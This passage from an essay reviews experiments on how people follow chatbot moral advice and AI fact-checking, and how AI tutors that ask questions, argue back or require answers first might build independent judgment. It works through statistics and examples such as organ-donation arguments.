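Landes and colleagues used only self-interested advice in the third experiment because it had influenced people more in the second. But people may follow such advice because it gives them permission to do what they already wanted. Someone who would like the extra $100 but feels bad about the uncle may need only a recommendation to take it. In an experiment by Irlenbusch and colleagues, advice that encouraged dishonesty made people more dishonest, but advice that encouraged honesty did not make them more honest. This was true of both human and AI advice. A bare recommendation to keep a promise might therefore have little effect, which would leave more for good reasons to add.

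The researchers had not predicted in their preregistration that absurd reasons would backfire, and they advise caution about this result. The experiment also lacked a group that judged the dilemma twice without any advice, so we don't know how far people would have moved anyway. If they would have drifted seven points towards the uncle without advice, the absurd text had no effect and the bare recommendation had an effect of 14 points. If they would have drifted three points the other way, the recommendation had an effect of only four points and the absurd text backfired by ten. The gap of nearly 14 points between the two groups is the same in either case, so it is good evidence that the absurd text persuaded people less than the bare recommendation did, but weaker evidence that it pushed them away.

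If the backfire is real, it has several possible causes. People may have decided that the chatbot had malfunctioned, or that there must be no good case for selling online if it could offer nothing better. The researchers had also told them they were helping to improve AdviceAI, so some may have wanted to show that they disapproved.

### A similar result on the footbridge

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl published a related experiment in 2026 as *Justification optional*. They gave 1,269 people the case of the stranger on the bridge, with advice for or against pushing him. The advice came with or without an argument, and the researchers attributed it to either ChatGPT or a moral adviser.

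An earlier version, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), gives some of the percentages. When ChatGPT argued for pushing the stranger, 70% of people thought pushing was right, and when it argued against, 27% did. When it recommended pushing without giving an argument, 77% thought pushing was right. If the groups were about equal in size, the 95% interval for the effect of adding an argument runs from a fall of 16 percentage points to a rise of 2. Adding an argument therefore can't have made ChatGPT's advice to push much more persuasive. This is stronger evidence than the laptop experiment that reasons make little difference, though it comes from a single famous dilemma. Participants could supply their own reasons here too, because it is obvious that pushing the stranger would save more lives.

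Krügel and his co-authors suggest that advice gives people an easy way out of a moral dilemma. Giving reasons did no more to increase the influence of a moral adviser's advice than of ChatGPT's, so they don't think chatbots created the problem, though chatbots may make it worse by making advice so easy to get. If they are right, people who find a dilemma hard should be the most willing to follow advice about it.

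In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) asked 130 people to judge two trolley cases and then showed them ChatGPT's arguments against their answers. About a third reversed their judgment in each case. Reversals were more common among people who had been less confident or had found the case harder, while general trust in AI did not predict them. But someone who weighs reasons properly should also be easier to persuade when the decision is close. The study was exploratory and never gave ChatGPT's recommendation without arguments, so it can't show whether uncertain people were following the arguments or only the verdict.

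### The condition that is missing

People who reject absurd advice, as in the squirrel example, are evidently not following the chatbot blindly, but this is little evidence of good discernment. Rejecting the idea that laptops have feelings takes only ordinary knowledge of the world, so people with good and poor discernment should do about equally well.

Landes and colleagues could have learned more by adding a fourth kind of advice, with reasons that sound sensible but contain a deliberate flaw. For example, the dilemma might mention that the seller owes $280 to the dentist and $180 for a car repair. One group would read the first text below and another group the second.

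- Sell the laptop online. You have a dental bill to pay, and the $300 will cover it.
- Sell the laptop online. You have a repair bill to pay, and the $300 will cover it.

The dental bill is a reason to prefer the online buyer because the uncle's $200 would not cover it, but the repair bill is not, since $200 would cover it. Even people who think the promise matters more than the money can accept this distinction. Readers of either text may also think of the extra $100 as a reason, but that should affect both groups equally. The researchers could swap the amounts of the two bills for half the participants, in case people give more weight to dental care than to car repairs.

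The invented figures below show how far three kinds of reader might move towards the advice.

| Reader | Sound reason | Subtly flawed reason | No reason | Absurd reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defers unless something looks wrong | 7 | 7 | 7 | −7 |
| Weighs reasons but misses the flaw | 12 | 12 | 7 | −7 |
| Weighs reasons and spots the flaw | 12 | 4 | 7 | −7 |

All three readers respond in the same way to absurd reasons, so that condition can't be used to tell them apart. The subtly flawed advice shows who notices the flaw, but the other conditions are needed to tell the reader who defers from the one who misses the flaw. Neither of these two distinguishes sound reasons from flawed ones. They differ only in whether advice persuades them more when it comes with a reason.

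A real sample would mix all three kinds of reader, and the averages could hide their differences, so researchers should also ask people whether the stated reason supports the recommendation, and why. Someone might see that the repair bill is irrelevant and still choose the online buyer for the money. From the slider alone, researchers could not tell that person from someone fooled by the argument. As in Ana's test, some arguments should also favour the other side, which here is the uncle.

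Nobody has run this fourth condition on these dilemmas, but experiments on factual questions suggest what it might show. Jones and colleagues instructed their advisers to argue for wrong answers as well as right ones. They found only limited evidence that true answers had an advantage, and only when people had been very confident at the start. The conversations persuaded people much more than bare hints did, but the reasons given may not explain this, because flattery had the strongest link with success of the strategies the researchers examined. In an experiment by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, described in Futurism's *Alarming Study Finds That Most People Just Do What ChatGPT Tells Them*, people followed a chatbot's correct advice 92.7% of the time and its wrong advice 79.8%. If moral advice is similar, subtly flawed reasons would persuade people nearly as well as sound ones.

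These experiments measure how people respond to a chatbot's advice, not what they learn from it. A tutoring trial could use the two texts about the bills before and after the lessons, with new dilemmas each time and without a chatbot's help. The results would show what kind of teaching Ana needs. If she weighs reasons but misses the flaw, she needs practice finding flaws. If her judgment shifts equally far whatever the reasons are, she may already be able to spot a flaw when she looks for one, and the tutor would first have to get her to read the reasons.

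## A month of conversations with an AI fact-checker

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) had people discuss news with a chatbot over a month and, as in the basic design, tested them on new items without it. Their experiment comes closest to testing whether persuasive conversations with an AI system teach people a skill they can use without it.

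### Three sessions with and without the chatbot

The material was 49 pairs of a headline and a picture, some from real news and some AI-generated. Participants took part at weeks 0, 2 and 4, in sessions of about 40 minutes. Each session had three phases:

1. Before AI, they judged four pairs alone, two real and two fake, and said how confident they were.
2. With AI, they discussed the same four pairs with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, for up to nine exchanges each, and judged them again.
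3. After AI, they judged four new pairs alone. In the second and third sessions they also judged two pairs from the session before.

The researchers recruited 105 people in the United States and Britain. Of these, 28 dropped out and 10 failed attention checks, which left 67.

The chatbot was instructed to persuade people of the right answer. It searched Google for the headline, examined the picture for signs of AI generation, and then argued with people who were wrong and reassured those who were right. In one published conversation, a participant saw a fake picture of the World Economic Forum with a headline about the exploitation of financial systems. The participant was 60% sure it was fake and asked who runs the Forum and how rich its founder is. The chatbot answered politely, mostly in the Forum's defence. The participant ended up 75% sure the picture was fake, but the chatbot never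 explained how to recognise a fake.

Talking to the chatbot raised accuracy by 21.3 percentage points on average (22.4, 15.3 and 26.1 in the three sessions). The researchers had removed six of the original 55 items because their system misclassified them, so people who copied its verdicts would nearly always have been right. The gain therefore doesn't show whether people weighed the evidence or deferred to the chatbot. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) reports that, in an experiment with a live fact-checking chatbot, wrong verdicts also significantly influenced what people believed.

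### More fakes accepted

After talking to the chatbot, people judged new items alone, and their accuracy on these items fell by 15.3 points between week 0 and week 4. The reported standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7 to 24 points.

Nearly all of the fall in accuracy was on fake items. In the fitted trends, accuracy dropped by about 26 points on fake items and 3 points on real ones. The estimate for real items is uncertain, with an interval from a 15-point fall to a 9-point rise.

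Accepting a fake item corresponds to accepting a flawed argument in Ana's test. In those terms, false acceptance rose a lot, while acceptance of real items hardly changed. The table applies these changes to invented starting figures.

| | Real items accepted | Fakes accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 0 (invented) | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| Week 4, with the reported changes | 77% | 56% | 0.59 | −0.44 |
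| Week 4, if only the threshold had moved | 94% | 56% | 1.37 | −0.83 |

With these starting figures, people have become both less discerning and more lenient. If they had only become more lenient, their acceptance of real items would have risen from 80% to 94%, which is too large a rise to be consistent with the data. But if they had accepted 90% of real items at the start, greater leniency alone would have raised that only to about 97%, which is consistent with the data. The paper shows accuracy levels only in charts and doesn't report d′ or c, but someone could calculate both from the public data.

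The pattern makes sense if people had stopped looking closely. They have to find something wrong with a fake to recognise it, so someone who glances at a picture and finds nothing will call it real, which is a mistake only when it is fake. Ana would show the same pattern if she stopped looking for flaws in arguments, but she might stop because she had lost the skill, was tired, or had got used to the chatbot doing it for her.

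### Lost skill, fatigue or habit

Rani and colleagues conclude that AI help "ultimately degrades long-term misinformation detection abilities", but the judgments people made at the start of each session give reason to doubt this. People made these alone too, and in the later sessions they made them two weeks after their last conversation with the chatbot, so a lasting loss of skill should have shown up there. Accuracy on these judgments fell by only 6.8 points over the month, which was not significant (the interval ran from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7).

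That interval includes both no fall and a fall as large as the one after AI use. The fact that only one of the two falls is significant also doesn't show that they differ. The fall after AI use was 8.5 points larger, but if we treat the two estimates as independent, the interval for this difference runs from about 21 points larger to 4 points smaller.

If accuracy after AI use really did fall further, the sessions themselves may have been the cause. By the final phase, people had had about nine exchanges with the chatbot on each of four news items, and by the third session they had already done this twice before. They may have been tired or bored. They may also have formed a habit of letting the chatbot check things, which wore off between sessions. Keyword counts suggest that people agreed with the chatbot more as the month went on, though the keywords included "okay" and "yes", which don't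 always signal agreement.

Such a habit can form quickly, and unaided performance can suffer within one session. In a reading comprehension experiment with 168 people, Liu and colleagues took away an AI assistant before the last three problems. Those who had been using it solved 76% of these problems, compared with 89% in a control group.

Rani and colleagues had no control group that judged news for a month without a chatbot, and they acknowledge that they need one to explain the decline. If such a group had fallen by 10 points as people lost interest in the task, the chatbot would account for only about 5 points of the 15-point decline. The decline is also measured from the test that followed the first conversations, not from "before the study started", as MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes it. If those conversations briefly made people more alert,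 part of the decline was only that effect wearing off.

Each person also judged only two new fakes in each final phase, so their accuracy on them could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The researchers spread the 49 items over the three sessions, and their statistical model allowed for differences between people but not between items. A few unusually convincing fakes in the last session could therefore look like a loss of skill. Seabrooke and colleagues guarded against this in their study of the game Bad News by swapping the sets of headlines for half the participants. The paper also reports 1,512 ratings before AI use, which is puzzling because 67 people judging four items in three sessions would produce 804.

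The dropouts are a smaller worry. They can't have caused the decline, because the same 67 people took every test. But more than a third of the recruits dropped out, and those who stayed may have been unusually patient or keen on the fee, so other people might respond differently.

The test may also have missed something people learned. One participant, sceptical at first, wrote at week 4 that the chatbot had taught them to check a story against several credible sources. That is good advice, but the test provided only a headline and a picture. Even GPT-4o, in preliminary trials with the prompt the researchers later used, classified only 43% of the sample items correctly from the picture alone, partly because it sometimes declined to answer. When it also had search results, it classified all of them correctly. Ana's test has less of this problem, because the flaw in a moral argument is usually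 in the text itself.

### Which conversations went with better judgment

The researchers also looked for kinds of conversation that might teach more. They had a language model label 21 kinds of move in the conversations, then correlated the more common moves with accuracy on fakes. These are some of the correlations.

| What the chatbot did | Share of conversations | Accuracy with the chatbot | Accuracy alone afterwards |
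|---|---|---|---|
| Asked guiding questions | 83% | −0.18 | 0.29 |
| Followed up on people's answers | 92% | −0.12 | 0.19 |
| Asked about oddities in the picture | 23% | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Asked what people already knew | 69% | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Asked how confident they were | 44% | −0.11 | −0.42 |
| Played devil's advocate | 12.5% | −0.56 | −0.24 |

Guiding questions, such as which details of a story someone could verify, were associated with worse judgments during the conversation and better ones afterwards. This may be because answering questions is slow but teaches people to check stories themselves. Danry told MIT News that AI systems that "tell" tend to foster reliance, while those that "ask" are better at getting people to learn.

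The study can't establish this because it didn't randomly assign people to chatbots that asked more or fewer questions. People who write thoughtful replies give a chatbot more to ask about, and they would probably do well on their own anyway. A chatbot asks few questions of people who say they are ready to move on, and they may not try hard on the test either.

The correlations also come from small samples. The paper gives 40 cases as 83.3%, which implies a total of 48, although there were 67 people and about 800 conversations. Only eight of the 48 lacked guiding questions, so the correlation for guiding questions depends on how those eight differed from the other 40. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.53. The researchers report correlations for at least eleven moves, each with two measures of accuracy, so we would expect about one of them to look this significant (p = 0.047) by chance.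 The devil's advocate result comes from six cases, fewer than the researchers' minimum of ten.

The result for confidence is statistically stronger (p = 0.003) but hard to interpret. In the published conversations, the chatbot asks for a confidence rating at the beginning and the end as part of the procedure, yet the language model found such a request in only 44% of cases. It is therefore unclear what the model was detecting. The result is not enough reason to stop asking Ana for confidence ratings on her answers, which her test needs to draw ROC curves.

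People's own accounts don't show reliably what helped them. The researchers classed 18 of the 67 participants as progressive learners, who began as sceptics and came to trust the chatbot. Some of them said it had taught them. The paper says these people's performance declined while they thought they were improving, but the decline it reports is an average over all participants, so the 18 may not have shared it. The classification was also loose. The paper uses one participant's remark about being "fairly passive" to illustrate both the group that grew more sceptical of the chatbot and the group that grew more dependent on it.

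### A larger experiment with a control group

Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, added the missing control group. They used real photographs with false captions. One showed a 2020 parade for President Trump in Amish Ohio, captioned with the claim that over 200,000 Amish voters in Pennsylvania had registered to vote for him in 2024. The researchers randomly assigned people in the United States, India and Singapore to a chatbot, a written fact-check, links to sources, or no fact-check. The chatbot asked a question at each of five steps before giving its verdict. About a week later, 2,142 people judged claims again without help.

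Immediately after the fact-checks, the chatbot group was slightly more accurate than the control group, by 0.097 standard deviations. The groups given the written fact-check or the links showed no significant gain. Over the following week, the chatbot group declined by 0.10 points on a five-point scale relative to the control group, which was not quite significant (p = 0.09), while the other two groups showed almost no change.

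Jaidka and colleagues say that this replicates the direction of the month-long study, but it does so only in part. On the same five-point scale, the chatbot's initial advantage was about 0.07 points, so losing 0.10 would leave people roughly level with the control group. That looks like a small benefit wearing off, and is little evidence that the chatbot left people worse off than if they had never used it. The stronger signs of harm depended on the analysis. In India, the decline was 0.38 standard deviations when the researchers measured it from the last false claim each person had judged, but it was not significant when they used the average of the earlier claims. One of the American comparisons tended in the opposite direction.

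Another weakness is that the accuracy score averages over all the items, which the paper describes mainly as fake news. If false claims outnumbered true ones, a chatbot that only made people more suspicious would have raised their scores.

Still, the experiment is a reason not to rely on the correlation with guiding questions. This chatbot was built around questions, but people showed no detectable benefit a week later. They may not have engaged much, since the logged conversations averaged about 3.4 messages and the dialogue had five steps. Few people replied at length to the chatbot's final summary, and most of those who did just accepted the verdict, as in "i agree with the conclusion".

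Longer studies are rare. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) notes that most research on AI-assisted decisions uses a single session, and that studies with repeated sessions have tended to measure whether people rely on the AI appropriately, not whether they can still reason without it. *Talk2AI* (2026) is a dataset from 770 Italian adults who had persuasive conversations with AI models in four waves. It is much larger than the month-long study, but it covers changes of opinion rather than unaided reasoning.

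### When the chatbot is always right

A chatbot's accuracy might itself make people learn less from it. Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, proposes that people learn to judge claims mainly by checking the evidence themselves, and that they check less when an assistant seems reliable. In his model, someone who has seen n verdicts, m of them right, estimates the assistant's reliability as

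(κρ₀ + m) / (κ + n)

where ρ₀ is the reliability they expected at first and κ is the number of verdicts that this expectation is worth. Suppose Ana expects her chatbot to be right 80% of the time, and this expectation counts for as much as ten verdicts. After twelve correct verdicts in a row, as many items as each person discussed with the chatbot over the month, her estimate rises to 20/22, or 91%. She has less reason to check the thirteenth, so she gets less practice just as her trust is growing.

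Trattner has only simulated this process. He also assumes that a correct explanation from another source follows every verdict, and Rani and colleagues describe no such feedback. We therefore can't say the theory explains their results, but it suggests an experiment in which some people learn that their chatbot sometimes makes mistakes.

It also suggests setting questions that people can't answer by copying the chatbot's verdict. Suppose the chatbot correctly tells Ana that a $180 repair bill is a bad reason for selling the laptop online at $300, because the uncle's $200 would cover it too. It could then ask her what would make it a good reason: a repair bill of $280, a different repair shop, or an uncle who lives further away. The verdict doesn't contain the answer, so she has to compare the bill with the two prices herself.

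Learning rules of this kind can have lasting benefits. Trattner cites research in which people who learned rules for assessing claims about medical treatments, from school lessons or a podcast, still benefited a year later.

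## Tutors that ask, oppose or make the learner answer first

In Rani and colleagues' experiment, people who spent a month with a chatbot that argued for the right answer were no better at judging news on their own afterwards. Other designs leave more of the work to the learner. The AI system may ask a question instead of giving a verdict, argue against the learner, or wait until the learner has answered before responding.

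Suppose Ana reads about two ways of running organ donation. Under an opt-in system, doctors may take organs after death only from people who registered as donors. Under an opt-out system, they may take them from anyone who did not register a refusal. Under either system, the government writes to every adult to explain the rules. Ana then reads this argument:

"Nobody should have to donate organs against their will. Under an opt-out system, anyone who objects can refuse. So the state should have an opt-out system rather than an opt-in one."

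The argument is flawed because people who object can also refuse under an opt-in system, by not registering. Being able to refuse is therefore no reason to prefer one system over the other. Ana's tutor could deal with this argument in several ways.

| Design | What Ana does first | What the tutor does | What Ana does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Reads the argument | Tells her that it is flawed, and why | Agrees or disagrees |
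| Question | Reads the argument | Asks whether people can refuse under an opt-in system | Answers, then judges the argument |
| Opposition | Gives her opinion | Argues against it | Defends her opinion or changes it |
| Answering first | Judges the argument | Gives a verdict and reasons | Keeps or changes her verdict |
| Objecting first | Judges the argument and looks for a flaw | Criticises her objection | Revises her verdict and repairs the argument |

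If the tutor explains, Ana can get everything right by copying. If she has to object first, her initial verdict and objection are her own work, and researchers can assess both before the tutor influences her.

### Explanations put as questions

In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) had 204 people judge whether statements about socially divisive topics were logically valid. One group got no feedback. The others got feedback from an AI system that was always right and gave its reasons either as an explanation or as a question.

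Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a page of advice for designers, shows one of the items. The claim is that no government action can bring about equality of opportunity, and the reason given is that Britain eventually repealed a 2010 equality bill. The AI system asks people whether the failure of one bill means that other government actions would fail too, whereas an explanation would have told them that it does not.

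People who got questions from an AI were significantly better at recognising flawed statements than people who got explanations or no feedback. MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking* adds that the questions made people want more information before deciding.

The reported gain is for flawed statements, so it could reflect either better discernment or general suspicion. Wanting more information is a good habit, but it could also result from either one.

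The wording of the question may also give the answer away. "Does one failed bill show that every other measure would fail?" invites the answer no, and a person could take the hint without thinking about bills. To rule this out, the AI system would have to ask equally doubtful-sounding questions about valid statements, which people who merely followed the tone would also reject.

People could see the AI system's feedback while they judged the statements, so the experiment doesn't show whether they learned to ask such questions themselves. The later evidence on that comes from the two experiments with fact-checking chatbots and consists of a doubtful correlation and a null result.

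*Beyond argumentation* reports an experiment in which Socratic dialogue with an AI system, which mainly asked probing questions, made people's political opinions more moderate. The transcripts suggest that this happened because people considered other points of view more, and that the quality of their arguments did not improve. The dialogue also had little effect on issues they had not discussed. Considering other views is a worthwhile result of a conversation about abortion, but Ana's test uses new topics and is about the quality of arguments. On this evidence, Socratic dialogue would not obviously help her with either.

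*Questions* (2025) proposes a taxonomy of questions, drawn partly from Socratic questioning, that a "reflection machine" could ask people before they make a decision. The paper includes no evidence on which questions teach people most.

### A tutor that chooses its move

Shi and colleagues designed LFTutor, a chatbot that teaches students about fallacies, because they found ordinary language models poor at arguing with students. In their pilot study, GPT-4o played both teacher and student. In 90% of the conversations, the teacher relied on a single strategy, suggesting that the student consider the broader context and balanced perspectives. In 53% of them, it never openly challenged the student.

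LFTutor goes through four steps each time the student replies:

1. It checks the reply against a list of the points on which the two have already disagreed. If the student has only repeated an example or assumption, it asks for a new one.
2. It works out what the reply needs. The student may be asking for clarification, may have given no evidence, may have left out the assumption that links the evidence to the claim, or may have given a complete argument with a flaw in it.
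3. It picks one response. In order of priority, it explains the flaw, asks for evidence, questions the assumption or refutes the argument.
4. A language model checks that the response does what it should, and LFTutor rewrites it if not.

The order in step 3 follows Toulmin's analysis of arguments into claim, grounds and warrant. Suppose Ana tells LFTutor that an opt-out system respects people's wishes better. This is a claim without grounds, so LFTutor would ask for evidence. If she replies that people can refuse under opt-out, she has given grounds but left out the warrant, the assumption that they can't refuse under opt-in. LFTutor would then ask about that assumption, and she might see for herself that it is false.

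Limiting the chatbot to one strategy per reply helped it keep its position. In 1,000 simulated conversations, LFTutor kept its position 87.9% of the time, compared with 8.7% for a GPT-4o tutor with simple instructions. In a smaller test, LFTutor's rate fell to 61% when it could use several strategies in the same reply. Another language model did the scoring. The 20 people in the trial also rated LFTutor as less likely to change its stance, though the difference was less pronounced (3.10 against 1.75 on a scale where 5 means that it never did).

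People argued less predictably than the simulated students. Some complained that the tutor's examples were too ideal, some gave counterexamples, and some appealed to emotion, as in "You don't care about my opinion". A tutor that does well against simulated students therefore still needs testing on people.

A tutor's refusal to concede helps only when the tutor is right. Shi and colleagues gave LFTutor texts from American presidential debates that contained fallacies, and its simulated students believed all of them, so it always counted as a failure if LFTutor changed its position. For the trial with people, the researchers chose two texts that participants had voted logically valid. The participants may have missed the flaws, which would make these texts good teaching material. But if a participant gave a good defence of one of the texts, LFTutor would still have scored better by rejecting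 that defence.

This matters more for moral arguments, where the right answer is less certain. A tutor for Ana should concede when she makes a good point, because if it keeps looking for flaws, it will teach her to do the same. Its designers could check whether it concedes by testing it with students who defend sound arguments well.

### A contrarian in the group

Some designers want AI systems to disagree with people as a matter of policy. *AI Should Challenge, Not Obey* (2024) calls such a system a provocateur. It asks where your arguments are weak and what you have assumed, instead of writing your report for you as an assistant would.

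*When Machines Join the Moral Circle* tested a contrarian AI teammate in student groups working on a moral question. The researchers randomly assigned 217 university students, recruited online, to 93 groups of three. In 31 groups, all three members were students. In 29 groups, two students had a supportive AI teammate that was warm and looked for consensus, and in 33, they had a contrarian one that questioned ideas and raised alternatives. Both AI teammates ran on GPT-5 and pretended to be human. Only 24% of students with the contrarian and 29% of those with the supportive teammate recognised it as an AI.

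The students had to decide how to program a self-driving car for an emergency. It could swerve and sacrifice its passenger to save ten pedestrians, stay on course and protect the passenger, or choose at random. Each student answered alone and gave reasons, discussed the question with the group for ten minutes, then answered alone again.

The researchers measured several features of the discussions and of the answers that followed.

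| Outcome | Students only | Supportive AI | Contrarian AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of claims with reasons or qualifications | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Drift between moral themes during the discussion (higher means more) | 6.48 | 4.16 | 4.72 |
| Estimated chance of changing one's answer | 17% | 21% | 30% |

The supportive AI teammate significantly raised the share of claims with reasons or qualifications. The contrarian made almost no difference, with a 95% interval from about −0.08 to 0.09. Both kept the discussion closer to its themes, though these groups also had one fewer human who could change the subject. The differences in how many people changed their answers could easily be due to chance. People's written reasons were not significantly more complex after a discussion with either AI teammate.

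According to the paper, the contrarian modestly broadened the moral considerations that students raised, but the word counts only weakly support this. Students in the contrarian's groups used more language about care and harm than those in student-only groups (8.3% of words against 7.8%), but care was already by far the most common theme. They used less language about authority (about 1.3% against 1.7%). A network analysis of which considerations appeared alongside which kinds of claim found no significant overall difference between the contrarian and student-only groups.

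None of these outcomes measures whether someone can tell a sound argument from a sophistical one. Under the scoring scheme, a student would get the highest grade for saying that the car should protect its passenger "because the passenger paid for it, at least in most cases". Someone who changes their answer may have noticed a flaw in their reasoning or given in to a clever bad argument.

A contrarian tutor could still be useful in training, because it gives students practice in defending a view and in dismissing its bad objections. A follow-up to the experiment could give each student new arguments afterwards, half of them flawed, about other moral questions. If the contrarian had only taught students to object to everything, they would accept fewer of the sound arguments.

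### Answering before seeing the advice

People who commit to an answer before getting advice can compare the two. Requiring an answer first is one kind of cognitive forcing, which means arranging a task so that people have to think before they can follow a recommendation.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and two colleagues compared three ways of presenting an AI system's suggestions. The task was to swap ingredients in meals to reduce the carbohydrates, and the suggestions were sometimes wrong. In the first, people decided alone, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer. In the second, they saw the suggestion only if they asked for it. In the third, they had to wait for it to appear.

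Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance, which here means following wrong suggestions, significantly more than showing people an explanation with each suggestion. However, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The benefit was greater for people high in Need for Cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys thinking hard.

Both findings are a problem for a tutor that people use by choice. Those who dislike the effort will switch to an easier chatbot, and those who stay will tend to be people who already liked thinking. A trial of such a tutor should therefore follow up everyone assigned to it, including those who gave up. Otherwise, researchers will mistake the keenness of the remaining users for an effect of the design. Microsoft's page also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire, and advises designers to test them on the people who will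 use the system.

People need to reject an AI system's wrong suggestions without also rejecting its right ones. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT with help from an AI system that was right 60% of the time. They saw its answer alone, with an expert's explanation, or with the probability it gave each option. The researchers plotted how often people agreed with the system when it was right against how often they recovered when it was wrong.

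The two rates describe how people respond to advice, just as H and F describe how they respond to arguments. In Danry and colleagues' experiment the AI system was never wrong, so people never had to recover from wrong advice.

Answering first could also improve the explanation that follows. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) argues that the usual explanations fail to teach because they justify the AI system's choice without considering what the person was thinking. The paper's system predicts what a person would probably choose and explains why its own choice is different. In an experiment with 628 people, these explanations improved people's ability to decide independently compared with the usual kind, and did not make decisions less accurate.

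For the argument about organ donation, the usual explanation would be that people can refuse under either system. In a contrastive explanation, the tutor might first grant that people can refuse under opt-out, which is probably why Ana found the argument convincing, and then point out that the conclusion compares two systems but the argument covers only one. If Ana has already answered and given her reasons, the tutor doesn't have to guess what she was thinking.

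This result is more relevant to Ana than the 2021 result because it concerns what people can do on their own. However, it compares one kind of AI explanation with another, not with practice alone.

### Hints in place of answers

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a school mathematics experiment in which students did better in practice with GPT-4 and then worse in an exam without it. These students used GPT Base, which behaved like ordinary ChatGPT. Another group used GPT Tutor, which, as Knowledge at Wharton explains, had input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers.

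The trial took place at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, it covered about fifty classrooms in three grades, with four 90-minute sessions on topics that made up about 15% of the semester's curriculum. In each session, students first solved practice problems with the help assigned to their group. The control group had only the textbook and their notes. Everyone then took an exam without AI.

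| Group | Practice, compared with control | Exam without AI, compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% better | 17% worse |
| GPT Tutor | 127% better | The harm largely disappeared |

The practice figures come from an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. Students with GPT Tutor did far better than anyone else during practice, but in the exam the guardrails mainly prevented the harm that GPT Base did.

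Bastani and colleagues found that students relied on GPT Base for solutions during practice. GPT Tutor made this harder by giving hints, but it also had teachers' input, so the trial can't show whether the hints alone would have been enough. That would be useful to know before building a moral tutor on this model. Teachers can give a mathematics tutor the right answer and students' usual mistakes. A moral tutor has nothing comparable unless its designers write arguments with known flaws and collect common objections.

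### Considering the opposite

In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested two instructions meant to make people judge evidence fairly. They gave students two studies of whether the death penalty deters murder, one finding that it does and the other that it doesn't. People usually think the study they agree with is better, and come away more convinced than before. Telling some students to be as objective and unbiased as possible did not help. The bias disappeared when others were told to ask themselves whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had found the opposite.

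Ana, who favours opt-out, can do the same with the argument about organ donation by reversing its conclusion. The reversed argument is that anyone who objects can refuse under an opt-in system, so the state should have opt-in rather than opt-out. Because she dislikes this conclusion, she quickly notices that people can also refuse under opt-out. She then only has to see that the same reply works against the argument she liked.

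The trick won't always reveal the flaw so clearly, because many arguments make no sense when reversed. It also doesn't guarantee better judgement. On the grid for Ana's test, considering the opposite should bring agreement (A) closer to zero, but discernment (D) rises only if she also finds out what is wrong with the bad arguments. For that, the tutor has to ask her to name the flaw.

### One exchange on organ donation

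A tutor could combine these ideas in a single exchange.

Ana reads the argument for opt-out, accepts it and puts her confidence at 80%. The tutor has not commented on the argument, so her verdict is a small test of how well she judges arguments without help.

**Objecting.** The tutor asks Ana to reverse the conclusion and then write down the most serious flaw she can find, or write that she finds none. It asks this whether or not she accepted the argument. Ana forgets to reverse the conclusion and writes that some people who object will never get round to filling in the form.

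**Reading the critique.** The tutor replies that this is a fair point and a reason to prefer opt-in. But it points out that the argument claimed only that people who object can refuse, which is still true of those who never get round to it. It then asks what someone who objects would have to do under an opt-in system, and Ana answers that they would have to do nothing. The tutor gives its full critique only after this answer. It says that people can refuse under both systems, so the freedom to refuse is no reason to choose opt-out.

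Ana changes her verdict to flawed, and the tutor asks her to repair the argument without changing its conclusion. She writes that many people who would be glad to donate never register, and that an opt-out system lets doctors use their organs to save lives. Doctors can't do this under an opt-in system, so her reason does favour opt-out.

The repair shows Ana that she can give up a bad argument without giving up her opinion. People may resist criticism of their own side less once they realise this. The repair also makes her use what she has just learned, because she has to understand why the old reason failed before she can write one that is true of only one system. Similarly, the students who mapped arguments had to work out a missing premise before they could finish the map.

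Still, when Ana changes her verdict after reading the critique, she may just be deferring to the tutor. The designers can discourage this by telling her that some critiques will be wrong and including a few that are. For example, the tutor might object that opt-out would fail because surgeons already have too much work. That may be a reason to hire more surgeons, but it has nothing to do with whether the freedom to refuse favours opt-out. Ana has to judge each critique as she would any other argument, before the tutor tells her whether it succeeds.

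The tutor should always correct its deliberate mistakes immediately. If it left the bad critique uncorrected, some learners would remember it, and the exercise would teach them the kind of argument it was supposed to protect them from.

Each stage of the exchange also produces data. If Ana's first verdicts improve over the weeks, she is learning to judge arguments alone, but if only her revised verdicts improve, she is getting better at using the tutor. Her first objections can show whether she is noticing more of the flaws or repeating the same complaint. Ana would still need a later unaided test, since the practice arguments may get easier and she knows she is in a lesson. But the practice records would let a teacher see early that a learner was starting to depend on the tutor.

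### When the argument has no flaw

The next argument is on the other side:

"Some people who object to donating will never get round to filling in a form. Nobody's organs should be taken against their will, and an opt-in system protects these people. So the state should have an opt-in system rather than an opt-out one."

This argument is sound in the working sense. An opt-out system does not protect people who object but never fill in the form, which is a reason to favour opt-in. But when the tutor asks Ana for the most serious flaw she can find, she writes that people will die waiting for a transplant.

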